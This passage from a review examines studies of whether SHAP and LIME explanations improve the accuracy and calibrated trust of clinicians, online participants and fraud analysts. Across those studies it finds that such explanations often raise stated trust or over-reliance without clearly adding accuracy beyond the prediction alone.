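Clinicians who see SHAP explanations usually say they like them. Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, showed 12 practising cardiologists reports that a language model had written from SHAP values. Each report covered a single heartbeat that a model had classified as normal or abnormal. One attributed an abnormal classification mainly to two features of the heart trace, a wide QRS complex and an inverted T-wave. Eleven of the 12 agreed that the SHAP-based report increased their trust in the prediction, nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid, and seven thought it could offer new clinical insights.

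The cardiologists made no diagnoses and never rated the predictions without the reports, so the 11 who agreed were estimating what difference the reports had made. The two examples in the paper are a textbook normal beat and an extra beat with classic signs. The model was right about both, so more trust was the right response, and a cardiologist who would believe any fluent report would have given the same answer as one who can tell a good report from a bad one. Khalid and colleagues say early in the paper that the explanations "significantly enhance diagnostic confidence". They are more accurate in their discussion of limitations, where they say the survey measured how clear, trustworthy and useful the reports seemed, not their effect on diagnosis.

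Interviews show more clearly which explanations clinicians prefer. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. Each saw one patient's predicted risk with three explanations: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals (altered laboratory values that would change the prediction) and a short rule based on two laboratory values. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first.

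They liked the speed and the familiar format. One cardiologist said that with a bar chart "you immediately know what matters". But seven of the 15 were unsure at some point what the SHAP values meant, even though the interviewers had briefly introduced each explanation. Some also wanted information that a SHAP value does not contain, such as the normal range for each laboratory test and how the patient's results had changed over time.

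Ten of the 15 clinicians said that the SHAP chart agreed with their own experience. One cardiologist had expected a particular heart hormone to matter most and said, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Such agreement is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the prediction is right. The hormone is an important sign of heart failure in general, so a chart that gives it the longest bar will look sensible for many patients, including some whose risk the model has misjudged. Familiarity counted against the two-value rule. The internist said, "I already knew that," and did not need the AI to repeat it.

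Several smaller surveys also measure this kind of agreement. In *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, nine laboratory staff compared SHAP-based explanations of 18 images with their own reasoning and agreed or somewhat agreed 96.9% of the time. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution gave SHAP explanations average scores between 3.60 and 4.60 on seven questions. The paper warns against taking these scores as evidence of clinical benefit.

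Low participation can bias such surveys in a tool's favour. Antoniadi, Galvin and colleagues (2022), in *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, invited all 28 members of a Dublin clinic's team to review a SHAP-based tool for people with motor neurone disease. Eight replied, and all of them preferred predictions with explanations. Seven said they would not use a system without explanations, although none of the eight had ever used a decision support system. The people most interested in such a tool were probably the most likely to answer. The survey still helped the designers by showing that some respondents were unsure how to interpret the output. Antoniadi and colleagues replaced the original SHAP graphic, which showed opposing increases and decreases in the prediction along a single line, with a bar chart and a written description of each input.

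Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies. They classed any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, however well designed, though they admit the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. By that rule, the surveys of five, eight and nine people would be high-risk, and those of 12 and 15 would be moderate-risk at best.

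The main problem with these surveys is that most have no comparison, which a larger sample would not solve. Clinicians may also like a prediction without an explanation. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* compared healthcare professionals' views of a model's output with and without an explanation. On questions about satisfaction and trust, between 57% and 74% gave at least slightly positive answers about the output alone. Adding the explanation did not significantly change their satisfaction, their trust or their understanding of how the model reached its recommendation. The result closest to significance was on whether the tool helped when they felt less confident about how to proceed (p = 0.056). This evidence is indirect because it concerns explanations in general, not SHAP or LIME in particular.

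An earlier study of treatment recommendations for sepsis had a more favourable result. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a survey of 23 clinicians in which SHAP explanations usually increased confidence in the model's predictions. Haas and colleagues report that clinicians also rated the system as more useful when it explained its recommendations. In practice, they followed some parts of a recommendation and overrode others with their own judgement, so a rating of the whole system gives little indication of which parts they followed.

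Clinicians' opinions of an explanation may not show whether it influenced them. In a study of how sonographers respond to a model's predictions and explanations, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite earlier findings that clinicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correspond to its influence on their decisions.

### Moving towards the advice

Bergomi and colleagues came closer to observing decisions. They asked ten clinicians in Pavia, five in emergency medicine and five in infectious diseases, to review patients who had come to hospital with COVID-19. A model had predicted whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. Each clinician saw ten cases, including five chosen because the model got them wrong. The clinicians knew some predictions were wrong but not which ones.

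Each case came with three explanations: a SHAP chart, a decision tree, and one from a separate model called a Bayesian network, which represents how the inputs depend on one another. SHAP was the favourite overall. The infectious disease specialists preferred it in 72% of their cases and the emergency physicians in 44%. An emergency physician who thought aloud while working liked that the decision tree resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use.

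On average, the clinicians agreed with 8.6 of the ten predictions (86%), although only five were correct. Bergomi and colleagues do not give separate averages for correct and wrong predictions. However, even if the clinicians accepted all five correct predictions, they must also have accepted an average of 3.6 of the five wrong ones, so over-reliance was at least 72%. It also follows that their answers matched the recorded outcome in at most 64% of cases.

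These figures are worrying if clinicians are expected to catch a model's mistakes, but two features of the study may have raised them. Every clinician saw the five correct predictions first, so the model had a perfect record until halfway through. The researchers chose this order so that early mistakes would not turn people against the explanations. The study also judged predictions by whether the hospital had admitted the patient during the pandemic. The think-aloud sessions suggested that many of the wrongly predicted patients were borderline, so some of the agreement with wrong predictions may have been reasonable.

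The study also can't show how much SHAP contributed, because the clinicians gave one verdict after seeing all three explanations and no group saw the predictions alone. The clinicians didn't record a decision before seeing the prediction, so the 86% includes some cases where they would have agreed with it anyway. Bergomi and colleagues recommend that future studies collect decisions before and after each explanation.

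The study shows that stated attitudes can be a poor guide to behaviour. Two of the ten clinicians had described themselves as sceptical of AI, yet both agreed with 90% of the predictions. The three who said they were familiar with AI agreed with between 70% and 80%. The groups are so small that this difference may be due to chance, but being sceptical did little to protect either clinician from accepting wrong predictions.

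*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* separated the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. The explanation, a list of the inputs that mattered most to the AI's suggestion, did not significantly increase how closely people followed the suggestion. This is indirect evidence about SHAP and LIME, because other methods can also produce such a list.

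The paper offers several possible reasons. The suggestion alone may already have persuaded nearly everyone who was open to persuasion. The explanation may have been too basic. Participants had many demanding decisions to make and may have settled early into a habit of using or ignoring the explanation. Several participants also commented that the inputs listed as important did not seem physiologically plausible.

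A doctor who sees an implausible reason and becomes less willing to follow the advice is using the explanation as its designers hoped. This helps the patient only if the advice was wrong. A model can find a real pattern that doctors do not recognise, and they may then reject good advice because the reason seems implausible. Average adherence does not show whether the rejected advice was good or bad. It might also hardly change if explanations made some people more willing to follow the advice and others less.

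Evidence from psychiatry suggests that explanations do not reliably protect clinicians from wrong advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations* describes an earlier study of a medication support tool in which explanations did not protect users from intentionally poor recommendations. Nicolson and colleagues cite a stronger finding, that explaining wrong predictions about antidepressants made clinicians' choices worse. Both findings are indirect evidence about SHAP and LIME.

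### Deciding correctly

The best-known medical test of a SHAP explanation measured accuracy. In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) presented Prescience, a system that predicts hypoxemia, a dangerous fall in blood oxygen. They trained and tested it on records from 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. Its display showed how far the patient's odds of hypoxemia were above or below normal and which factors accounted for the difference.

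In one example, the odds of hypoxemia in the next five minutes were 2.4 times normal. A high body mass index multiplied the odds by 1.9, and a low tidal volume, meaning that the patient was taking in little air with each breath, multiplied them by 1.4. A normal pulse multiplied them by 0.75, and all the other factors together by 1.2. The factors multiply because Lundberg and colleagues calculated the Shapley values for the logarithm of the odds. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers:

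$$0.75\times1.4\times1.9\times1.2\approx2.4$$

Five practising anaesthesiologists reviewed recorded operations. They estimated the risk of hypoxemia at any time during an operation about to begin (198 cases) and in the next five minutes of an operation under way (523 moments). For about half of the cases they saw only the patient's data, and for the rest they also saw the system's risk estimate and its explanation. Three of them had the system's help with one half of the cases and two with the other half, so nobody judged the same case twice.

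The results are areas under the curve (AUC), which measure the probability that someone rates a randomly chosen case in which hypoxemia followed as higher risk than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| | Before the operation | Next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesiologists with patient data only | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Anaesthesiologists with data, risk estimate and explanation | 0.76 | 0.78 |
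| Model alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Assistance clearly improved the clinicians' estimates, but the study had no prediction-only arm. The model was much better at this task than the clinicians, so they could have gained a great deal just by copying its number. For estimates made before the operation, copying would have given them an AUC of 0.83, compared with the 0.76 they achieved with the explanation.

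The published results could mean that the explanation helped, had no effect or did harm. If a prediction-only group had scored 0.70 before the operation, the explanation would have added 0.06, perhaps by persuading doubtful doctors to take the prediction seriously. If the group had scored 0.76, the explanation would have added nothing. If it had scored 0.80, the explanation would have lowered the score, perhaps by giving doctors reasons to dispute a prediction that was better than their own.

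The team also did worse than the model alone, so the study did not find complementary performance. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that when the anaesthesiologists moved their estimates away from the model's, they were more likely to be wrong than right. Some of the shortfall may be noise, because a person who gives hundreds of risk estimates will not use the scale the same way each time. But an explanation is supposed to help people see when to depart from the model, and with the explanation on screen their departures made the ranking worse overall, though they might have made it even worse without the explanation.

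Lundberg and colleagues reported p-values all below 0.0001 for the benefit of assistance, but they calculated them by resampling the cases. The p-values therefore account for how the result might vary with a different set of cases, but not with five other anaesthesiologists. This makes them weaker evidence about other doctors than they appear.

The test cases were also clearer than many that arise in practice. For the five-minute task, a case counted as hypoxemia only if blood oxygen had been at 95% or higher for ten minutes and then fell to about 92% or lower within the next five. It counted as a negative only if the level stayed at 95% or higher for the ten minutes before and after. The researchers excluded cases that met neither definition. About a third of the chosen moments came just before an episode, far more than in ordinary surgery. AUC does not depend directly on how common the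 episodes are, but seeing so many may make doctors more alert to them.

From these results, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that Prescience could help doctors anticipate another 2.4 million episodes a year in the United States. They assumed that doctors now anticipate 15% of episodes and would anticipate 30% with Prescience. Doctors would not necessarily prevent the episodes they anticipated.

The explanation might matter most for prevention. If it shows that low tidal volume is raising the risk, the anaesthesiologist has a possible cause to check and perhaps correct, whereas a high risk estimate alone shows only that something needs attention. Lundberg and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the model's risk prediction depended on drugs and settings under the anaesthesiologist's control. In their experiment, however, doctors only estimated risk, which the model could do without any explanation.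 They were not asked what they would do, so the experiment may have missed the explanation's main benefit.

SHAP shows which inputs influenced the model's estimate, but changing one of those inputs will not necessarily change the patient's outcome. For example, the model associated low exhaled carbon dioxide with more hypoxemia, though Lundberg and colleagues caution that the low readings may only reflect an underlying lung disease.

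The same study shows why clinicians' agreement with an explanation is a poor test of a model. Lundberg and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the anaesthesiologists' unaided estimates and compared which inputs influenced each model's predictions. The original model depended strongly on recent blood oxygen readings. The anaesthesiologists gave those readings less weight and seemed equally influenced by other signs, such as exhaled carbon dioxide and ventilation pressure. A doctor who judged the original model by how closely its explanations matched her own reasoning might have rated it lower, although it predicted better than the doctors did.

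*Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reports that SHAP has become the dominant explanation method for prediction models in anaesthesiology, but the field still has no standard framework for evaluating explanations.

### Evidence from medical images

Some controlled studies of medical images measure whether clinicians answer correctly. They are indirect evidence on SHAP and LIME charts, because a mark on an X-ray, unlike a bar beside a laboratory value, shows the doctor where to look.

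*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* compared diagnostic advice with and without annotations on the image. Physicians were most accurate when they received annotated advice labelled as coming from an AI, and those who were not specialists in the task benefited most. However, all the advice was correct, so a physician who accepted it without looking at the X-rays would have had a perfect score. The experiment shows that annotations can help people use correct advice, but it did not test how they respond to incorrect advice.

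Haas and colleagues describe a study of radiologists in which some of the model's predictions were wrong. Radiologists who saw heatmaps were more accurate than those who used the same kind of system without explanations, but they overruled the wrong predictions less often.

Written explanations can cause a similar problem. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a study of skin images published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Explanations from a language model increased people's confidence even when the model was wrong, and people often found vague or generic reasons more convincing. Clinicians resisted wrong advice better than other participants and performed best when they saw only the prediction. In Khalid and colleagues' system, a language model turns SHAP values into a report, so their cardiologists may have been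 responding partly to the fluency of the writing.

Across the 51 imaging studies in their review, Ud Din and colleagues found that attribution-based explanations were more often associated with better opinions among clinicians, and less clearly related to decisions and over-reliance. Explanations based on similar cases or recognisable medical concepts did better in several studies, improving both opinions and objective measures.

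## Experiments with lay participants: following correct and wrong predictions

Most experiments with lay participants include a prediction-only arm, which few of the clinical studies had. For tasks that need no training, such as judging whether a review is favourable, researchers can recruit hundreds of people online, enough to fill several groups. They also choose the cases, so they know which of the model's predictions are wrong.

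On accuracy, these experiments mostly agree that explanations add little to a prediction. They agree less about over-reliance.

### LIME highlights with an evenly matched model

The anaesthesiologists who used Prescience could have done well just by copying the predictions of a much better model. To avoid this, Bansal and colleagues matched the model's accuracy to their participants'. They recruited 1,626 people through Mechanical Turk for three tasks.

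In two of the tasks, participants judged whether a beer review or a book review was positive or negative. In pilot studies, people working alone got 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews right. For each task, the researchers then picked 50 clear-cut reviews, of which the model, a neural network, got 42 (84%) right and eight wrong. Participants earned five cents for each correct answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or a dollar for above 95%, so nobody could earn a bonus by always following the model. After each review, they found out whether they had been right.

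Each group had about 100 people. One group worked alone, and another saw the model's prediction and its confidence. Other groups also saw highlights from LIME. Some participants saw them only for the predicted answer, and others for both answers. Bansal and colleagues chose LIME after human judges consistently ranked its explanations of this network above those of the other systems they tried.

On beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate. People who saw the prediction and confidence reached 89%, achieving complementary performance. People who also saw LIME highlights for the predicted answer reached 88%, which was not significantly different (p = 0.24). Given the size of the groups and the spread of their scores, the highlights are unlikely to have raised accuracy by much more than one percentage point. On book reviews, the highlights also made no significant difference (p = 0.22).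 The advice itself helped less there, as people who saw the prediction and confidence were only 2.2% more accurate, in relative terms, than people working alone.

The overall figure for beer reviews averages two opposite changes. People who saw LIME highlights for the predicted answer did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong than people who saw only the prediction and confidence. Because the question had only two possible answers, this means they followed the model more in both cases, so under-reliance fell and over-reliance rose. The model made 42 correct predictions and eight wrong ones, so a one-point gain on the correct predictions offsets a loss of just over five points on the wrong ones.

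Bansal and colleagues tested the overall differences for significance and presented the split between correct and wrong predictions as a further analysis. The loss of accuracy on wrong predictions also depends on only eight reviews. Their pilot study, which used highlights from a linear classifier, had shown the same pattern, which makes the loss more believable.

The book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong, people who saw LIME highlights for the predicted answer were 5% more accurate than people who saw only the prediction and confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this happened because most of the model's mistakes on book reviews were easy to recognise, so participants may have learned to rely on it less after seeing a few. One wrote that they tried to take its advice at first but "stopped after I got 2 incorrect answers". In a sample of such comments, 30% of the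 people who judged book reviews said they mostly ignored the model, compared with 23% for beer reviews. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary how obvious the mistakes were, and eight book reviews could differ from eight beer reviews in many other ways.

### Why confidence was hard to improve on

The confidence score already gave participants a good idea of where the model's mistakes were. In both review tasks, the model was wrong on only one of the 25 reviews where it was most confident and on seven of the other 25. Someone who followed every confident prediction and got 82% of the remaining reviews right on her own would score 89%, the same as the participants who saw the prediction and confidence for beer reviews. Real participants were surely less systematic, and the reviews where the model was less confident were probably harder for people too. Still, a simple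 rule based on confidence could give them most of that accuracy, which left little for the highlights to improve.

Bansal and colleagues tested adaptive highlights, which showed only the words supporting the predicted answer when the model was confident and added the words supporting the opposite answer when it was not. This made people less willing to agree with low-confidence predictions, as intended, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Because 18 of the 25 low-confidence predictions were correct, participants still had to work out which seven to reject.

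To test whether better highlights would help, another group saw adaptive highlights that one of the researchers had picked by hand. This group was not significantly more accurate than the group that saw LIME's adaptive highlights, on beer reviews (p = 0.19) or book reviews (p = 0.43). On beer reviews, however, 70% of those who saw the hand-picked highlights called the model's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the prediction and confidence. Some participants also said that highlights helped them read faster, which could be a benefit even if accuracy stays the same.

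For the third task, participants answered 20 logic questions from a prep book for the American law-school admission test. The model was right on 65% of them, close to the 67% that people had scored in a pilot study. One of the researchers wrote the explanations, shortening the book's explanations of the correct answers and adding supporting arguments for the other options. Because the explanations did not come from LIME, the results are indirect evidence, but they resemble those for beer reviews. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with showing just the prediction and confidence (p = 0.64), and explaining only the predicted answer made people less accurate when the model was wrong. A well-written argument for a wrong answer can apparently mislead people much as highlighted words can.

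### SHAP charts and displayed confidence

Every group in Bansal and colleagues' study that saw a prediction also saw its confidence. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared displayed confidence and SHAP with a plain prediction. Participants guessed whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. Few Mechanical Turk workers know much about this, so a column beside each fact showed how many out of ten people with that characteristic earned more than $50,000.

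After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more. Participants gave their own answer first, and those shown predictions then chose between their answer and the model's if the two differed. The researchers deliberately included many low-confidence predictions, with eight cases from each of five confidence bands between 50% and 100%. As a result, the model was right on about 75% of these cases, compared with 84% on its ordinary test data.

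The first experiment had 72 participants, nine in each of eight groups, and did not involve SHAP. Half the groups saw the model's confidence. Participants in these groups chose the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, whereas the other participants relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. However, seeing the confidence did not make decisions more accurate. Participants were 65% accurate on their own and struggled with many of the same cases as the model, so they often had no better answer when a prediction was doubtful.

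The second experiment tested SHAP on just nine people, who saw the prediction with a bar chart of SHAP values but no confidence score. Zhang and colleagues compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that saw only the prediction and one that also saw the confidence score. People with the SHAP chart switched to the model's answer about as often as those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.66), regardless of how confident the model was. Accuracy was slightly lower with the chart, but it did not differ significantly among the three groups (p = 0.46).

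This is weak evidence that SHAP has no effect. An average over nine people can easily hide a substantial difference, and the SHAP participants were recruited in a later round rather than being randomly assigned with the others. Zhang and colleagues also split the results by the model's confidence, not by whether it was right, so they did not measure over-reliance directly. The split is still informative because they had checked that the confidence scores were accurate, which implies that the model was wrong on about 45% of the cases in the lowest band and 5% in the highest. Someone who could spot doubtful predictions from the SHAP chart should have switched less often in the lowest band, but the nine participants showed no sign of doing so.

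### SHAP among several ways to explain a loan decision

Cau and Spano (2025) ran a larger test of SHAP in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. They split 288 people into six groups and asked them to approve or reject loan applications. One group decided without the model's help. A prediction-only group saw the model's prediction, its confidence and a statement that it had been 83% accurate on test data. The other four groups also saw an explanation: a SHAP bar chart, three similar applications, an if-then rule, or three counterfactuals (altered applications that the model would have decided differently).

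Participants practised on eight applications with feedback and then judged eight more without it. The model was right on five of these eight and wrong on three. Cau and Spano deliberately included this many errors to see how people would respond to them.

The researchers expected the SHAP group to be the most accurate, but the result (p = 0.035) missed the significance threshold of 0.01, which they had set because they were testing several hypotheses. The estimated odds of a correct decision were about 1.4 times as high for the SHAP group. Since the paper's baseline is people who worked alone, this probably reflects the combined benefit of the prediction, confidence and SHAP chart. It does not show that the chart added anything to the prediction.

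Cau and Spano also report how often people followed each of the eight predictions, combining all five groups that saw the model's advice.

| Model's prediction | Displayed confidence | Participants who followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | 90.4% |
| Correct | High | 85.4% |
| Correct | Low | 71.2% |
| Correct | Low | 56.2% |
| Correct | Low | 44.2% |
| Wrong | High | 85.4% |
| Wrong | High | 72.9% |
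| Wrong | Low | 72.1% |

On average, people followed 69% of the correct predictions and 77% of the wrong ones. They made the right decision only 52% of the time, while always following the model would have given them 62.5%. Over-reliance was very high across the whole experiment, but the table combines people who saw SHAP with people who saw other explanations or none, so it cannot show whether SHAP improved or worsened these results.

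Misleading confidence scores were part of the problem. Participants followed high-confidence predictions significantly more often, which would normally be sensible, but the model was wrong on two of the four high-confidence applications and only one of the four low-confidence ones. The scores were also hard to interpret because they came from a separate measure of uncertainty and were not probabilities of being right. The low scores ranged from 9% to 43%, although a model choosing between two answers should assign a probability of at least 50% to the one it picks.

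In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, by contrast, confidence was low for seven of the eight mistakes. An explanation can help much more when the confidence score is as misleading as it was in the loan experiment, but even there the SHAP group did not clearly do better than the others.

Cau and Spano also examined whether each explanation had different effects on correct and wrong predictions. They report significant differences for counterfactuals but none for SHAP. They conclude that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct predictions, but their accuracy results suggest a different reading. If the analysis used wrong predictions as its reference point, a common choice, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the model was wrong and left them almost unchanged when it was right. They would then have reduced over-reliance without increasing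 under-reliance, which is what designers of explanations hope for. The analysis was exploratory and included only three wrong predictions, so it needs repeating.

Participants found the counterfactuals significantly harder to understand than the SHAP charts. Eight called SHAP helpful or clear in their written comments, but ten wanted to know more about why each attribute had the weight it did.

### Real and random highlights with a much better model

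Explanations appear to help most when people are unlikely to do the task well alone. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports the fake-review experiment that Bansal and colleagues list. The genuine reviews were of Chicago hotels, and paid writers wrote the fake ones. Highlights marked the ten most influential words in each review, with darker shades for larger weights. The weights came from a linear classifier, so the experiment is only indirect evidence on SHAP and LIME.

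Each group had 80 people, who judged 20 reviews each.

| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Prediction and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The model alone scored 87.0%. Bansal and colleagues list the team's score as 74.6%, which comes from the group that saw the accuracy statement but no highlights.

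Highlights raised the accuracy of participants who saw a prediction by 10.6 percentage points, far more than in the other experiments. However, participants working alone performed close to chance and the model was right on nearly nine in ten reviews, so following it more often was bound to help. Telling participants the model's accuracy helped at least as much as the highlights did.

Lai and Tan also tested a placebo explanation that highlighted the same number of words at random. People followed 78.7% of predictions with the real highlights and 73.4% with the random ones, a significant difference (p < 0.001), so the choice of words mattered. Both rates were higher than with the prediction alone, which the published accuracy figures imply people followed at most about 66% of the time. On that basis, random highlights produced more than half of the increase that real highlights did.

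With real highlights, participants' overall accuracy of 72.5% implies that they followed about 79% of the correct predictions and 74% of the wrong ones. Lai and Tan found that people followed correct predictions more often in all five groups they examined, and concluded that participants could somewhat tell when the model was right. The difference was not significant in three of those groups, including the one with real highlights. Zhang and colleagues point out that the additions to the prediction made people more willing to accept it whether or not it was correct. This seems to describe the effect of the highlights better. They increased accuracy because the model was usually right, and would have been much less useful with a weaker model.

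Other details also made people more willing to follow the model, even when those details gave them no reason to. In a further test, Lai and Tan told some participants that the model was about 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing between its two possible answers. These participants still followed it significantly more often than those told nothing about its accuracy. When the statement added that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times", participants followed it about as often as those told nothing.

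### Rules from LIME's authors

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, used explanations from Anchors, a later method by LIME's developers, and called them "anchor LIME". Anchors produces an if-then rule for a prediction, such as a combination of age and number of previous offences. As long as the rule holds, changing the other inputs should rarely change the prediction. The rule doesn't give each input a score or show which inputs counted against the prediction, so the experiment is indirect evidence on LIME and SHAP.

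The 300 participants predicted either people's incomes or whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with a rule. Each participant judged 50 cases and received feedback after every decision. The model was about 84% accurate on incomes and 69% accurate on reoffending.

On the income task, seeing the prediction clearly improved people's accuracy with or without a rule, and adding the rule made no significant difference (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, neither the prediction alone nor the prediction with a rule made a significant difference. People who worked alone were right 63.7% of the time, so copying the model every time would have raised their accuracy by only about five percentage points.

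This experiment tested whether explanations help people distinguish between correct and wrong predictions. Participants had some ability to spot the model's errors, as they followed correct predictions significantly more often than wrong ones. This gap was larger for predictions about income than for those about reoffending. The explanatory rules did not significantly change how often people followed the model overall (p = 0.62) or the size of the gap.

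Only 14 of the 200 people who had the model's help were more accurate than the model on the same cases. When predicting reoffending, ten of the 50 people who saw only the model's predictions outperformed it, compared with three of the 50 who also saw rules. That difference may be due to chance, but Alufaisan and colleagues had expected the opposite.

### Tasks people know well or poorly

The most favourable result comes from *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021), which compared a familiar task with an unfamiliar one. Wang and Yin asked 782 people to predict whether defendants would reoffend and 561 to predict whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of participants had said they knew more about the reoffending task. For each of 32 cases, participants in the main experiment gave their own answer, saw the model's prediction, and then made a final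 decision.

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, one group for each task saw no explanation. The others saw the importance of each input, the contribution of each input to the prediction at hand, similar cases, or counterfactuals. Contributions are what SHAP and LIME provide. The paper's abstract describes the methods as common ones that work with any model but doesn't name SHAP or LIME, so the results are best treated as close but indirect evidence about them.

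Wang and Yin judged the explanations by whether they helped people understand the model, helped them recognise when it was uncertain, and improved the calibration of their trust, so that they trusted the model when this was warranted and not otherwise. On the reoffending task, contributions met more of these standards than the other explanations. Counterfactuals did not seem to improve calibration. On the forest task, many explanations met none of the standards. Cau and Spano, summarising the experiment, add that the advantage of contributions on the familiar task did not depend on the model's complexity.

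This fits the idea that people need to know the subject to judge a model's reasons, as with the snow behind the husky. But the two tasks differ in other ways too. Wang and Yin also relied on how much people thought they knew, and a person's confident beliefs about crime may be wrong. As Cau and Spano note, meeting more of the three standards does not necessarily mean more accurate decisions.

### Where the results agree and conflict

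None of these experiments clearly shows that SHAP or LIME improves lay people's accuracy more than a prediction alone does. The evidence against a benefit is strongest for LIME highlights on beer reviews, where the experiment is unlikely to have missed one. It is much weaker for SHAP, because Zhang and colleagues tested it on nine people and Cau and Spano's main analysis does not clearly separate the effect of the SHAP chart from that of the prediction. Lai and Tan's large gain does not contradict this, since it came from a different kind of explanation and a model far more accurate than its users.

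Explanations made people follow a model more often in some experiments but not in others. Highlighted words had this effect for fake hotel reviews and beer reviews, including when the model was wrong. SHAP charts and Anchors rules had no detectable effect on how often people followed predictions about income or reoffending. Highlights may have more influence because they mark the text people are reading, whereas people can ignore a chart or rule beside a table. But no experiment used the same explanation method on both text and tables, so the difference could equally come from the methods, the tasks or the size of the groups. Zhang and colleagues could have missed a sizeable effect because they had only nine people. That is less likely for Alufaisan and colleagues, who had 100 people with rules and 100 without.

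The results for reoffending also differ. Wang and Yin found that showing each input's contribution helped people calibrate their trust, while Alufaisan and colleagues found no benefit from rules. Contributions may be more useful than rules for this task because they also show the evidence against a prediction. The groups that saw no explanation may have differed too, because Alufaisan and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right. Frequent feedback can teach people when to doubt a model even without an explanation.

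## Fraud and bank analysts: what changed when the experiment changed

Fraud analysts know their task, unlike most of the online participants. Experiments with them have also included a prediction-only arm, which most of the clinical studies lacked. The main evidence comes from Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software, and its academic partners. They ran an experiment with three professional analysts, then repeated it with the same three under more realistic conditions, and some of the results reversed.

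### Students checking alerts

An earlier study, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019), tested whether SHAP helps people identify false alerts raised by software, a task that staff at banks and many other organisations face. Most participants were students who knew some machine learning, and they checked predictions about incomes and school grades. Van Ipenburg worked at the Dutch bank Rabobank, but the study did not involve bank staff or alerts from a bank.

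In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model had correctly classified people as earning more than $50,000 a year. For each person, they saw five facts and the model's confidence. They judged ten cases twice, first without a SHAP chart and then with one. They were right 59% of the time without the chart and 61% with it (p = 0.35).

A non-significant difference may only mean that a study was too small, so Weerts and colleagues also ran an equivalence test. It ruled out a difference larger than five percentage points, the threshold they had chosen. The chart also made no meaningful difference to the mental effort students reported. This is some of the firmest evidence that a SHAP chart adds little to a confidence score, although the students gave an answer before they saw the chart and may have been reluctant to change it.

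The second experiment avoided that problem by showing participants everything at once. The 57 participants, mainly graduate students, checked predictions about whether pupils would pass mathematics, using 13 facts about each pupil. SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy, but the estimate is too imprecise to add much to the first experiment. The odds of a correct answer with SHAP could have been anywhere from half to 2.6 times the odds without it.

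Participants did pay attention to the SHAP charts. When explaining their answers about one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw that absences had a large SHAP value mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 without SHAP. In the first experiment, some groups of students wrote that they had mentally adjusted the model's confidence when a SHAP value looked unreasonable. One group noticed that a capital gain had *lowered* a person's predicted chance of a high income, and discounted it. Designers hope for this kind of reasoning, but it didn't make the students measurably more accurate.

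### Three analysts and a sample that was half fraud

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) studied explanations in a real workplace. An online retailer uses a model to score every payment for fraud risk. The system automatically approves low-risk payments and declines high-risk ones, and human analysts decide most of the cases in between. Three of these analysts took part in the study.

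The analysts reviewed only payments the model was unsure about, so the score often gave them no clear prediction to accept or reject. The experiment therefore can't measure over-reliance the way the loan and review experiments did, but it can measure whether the analysts decided correctly and how long they took.

The analysts first worked from the transaction data alone, then also saw the model's score, and finally saw the score with an explanation. The explanation listed the six inputs with the largest attributions, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. The attributions came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models made of decision trees.

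| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
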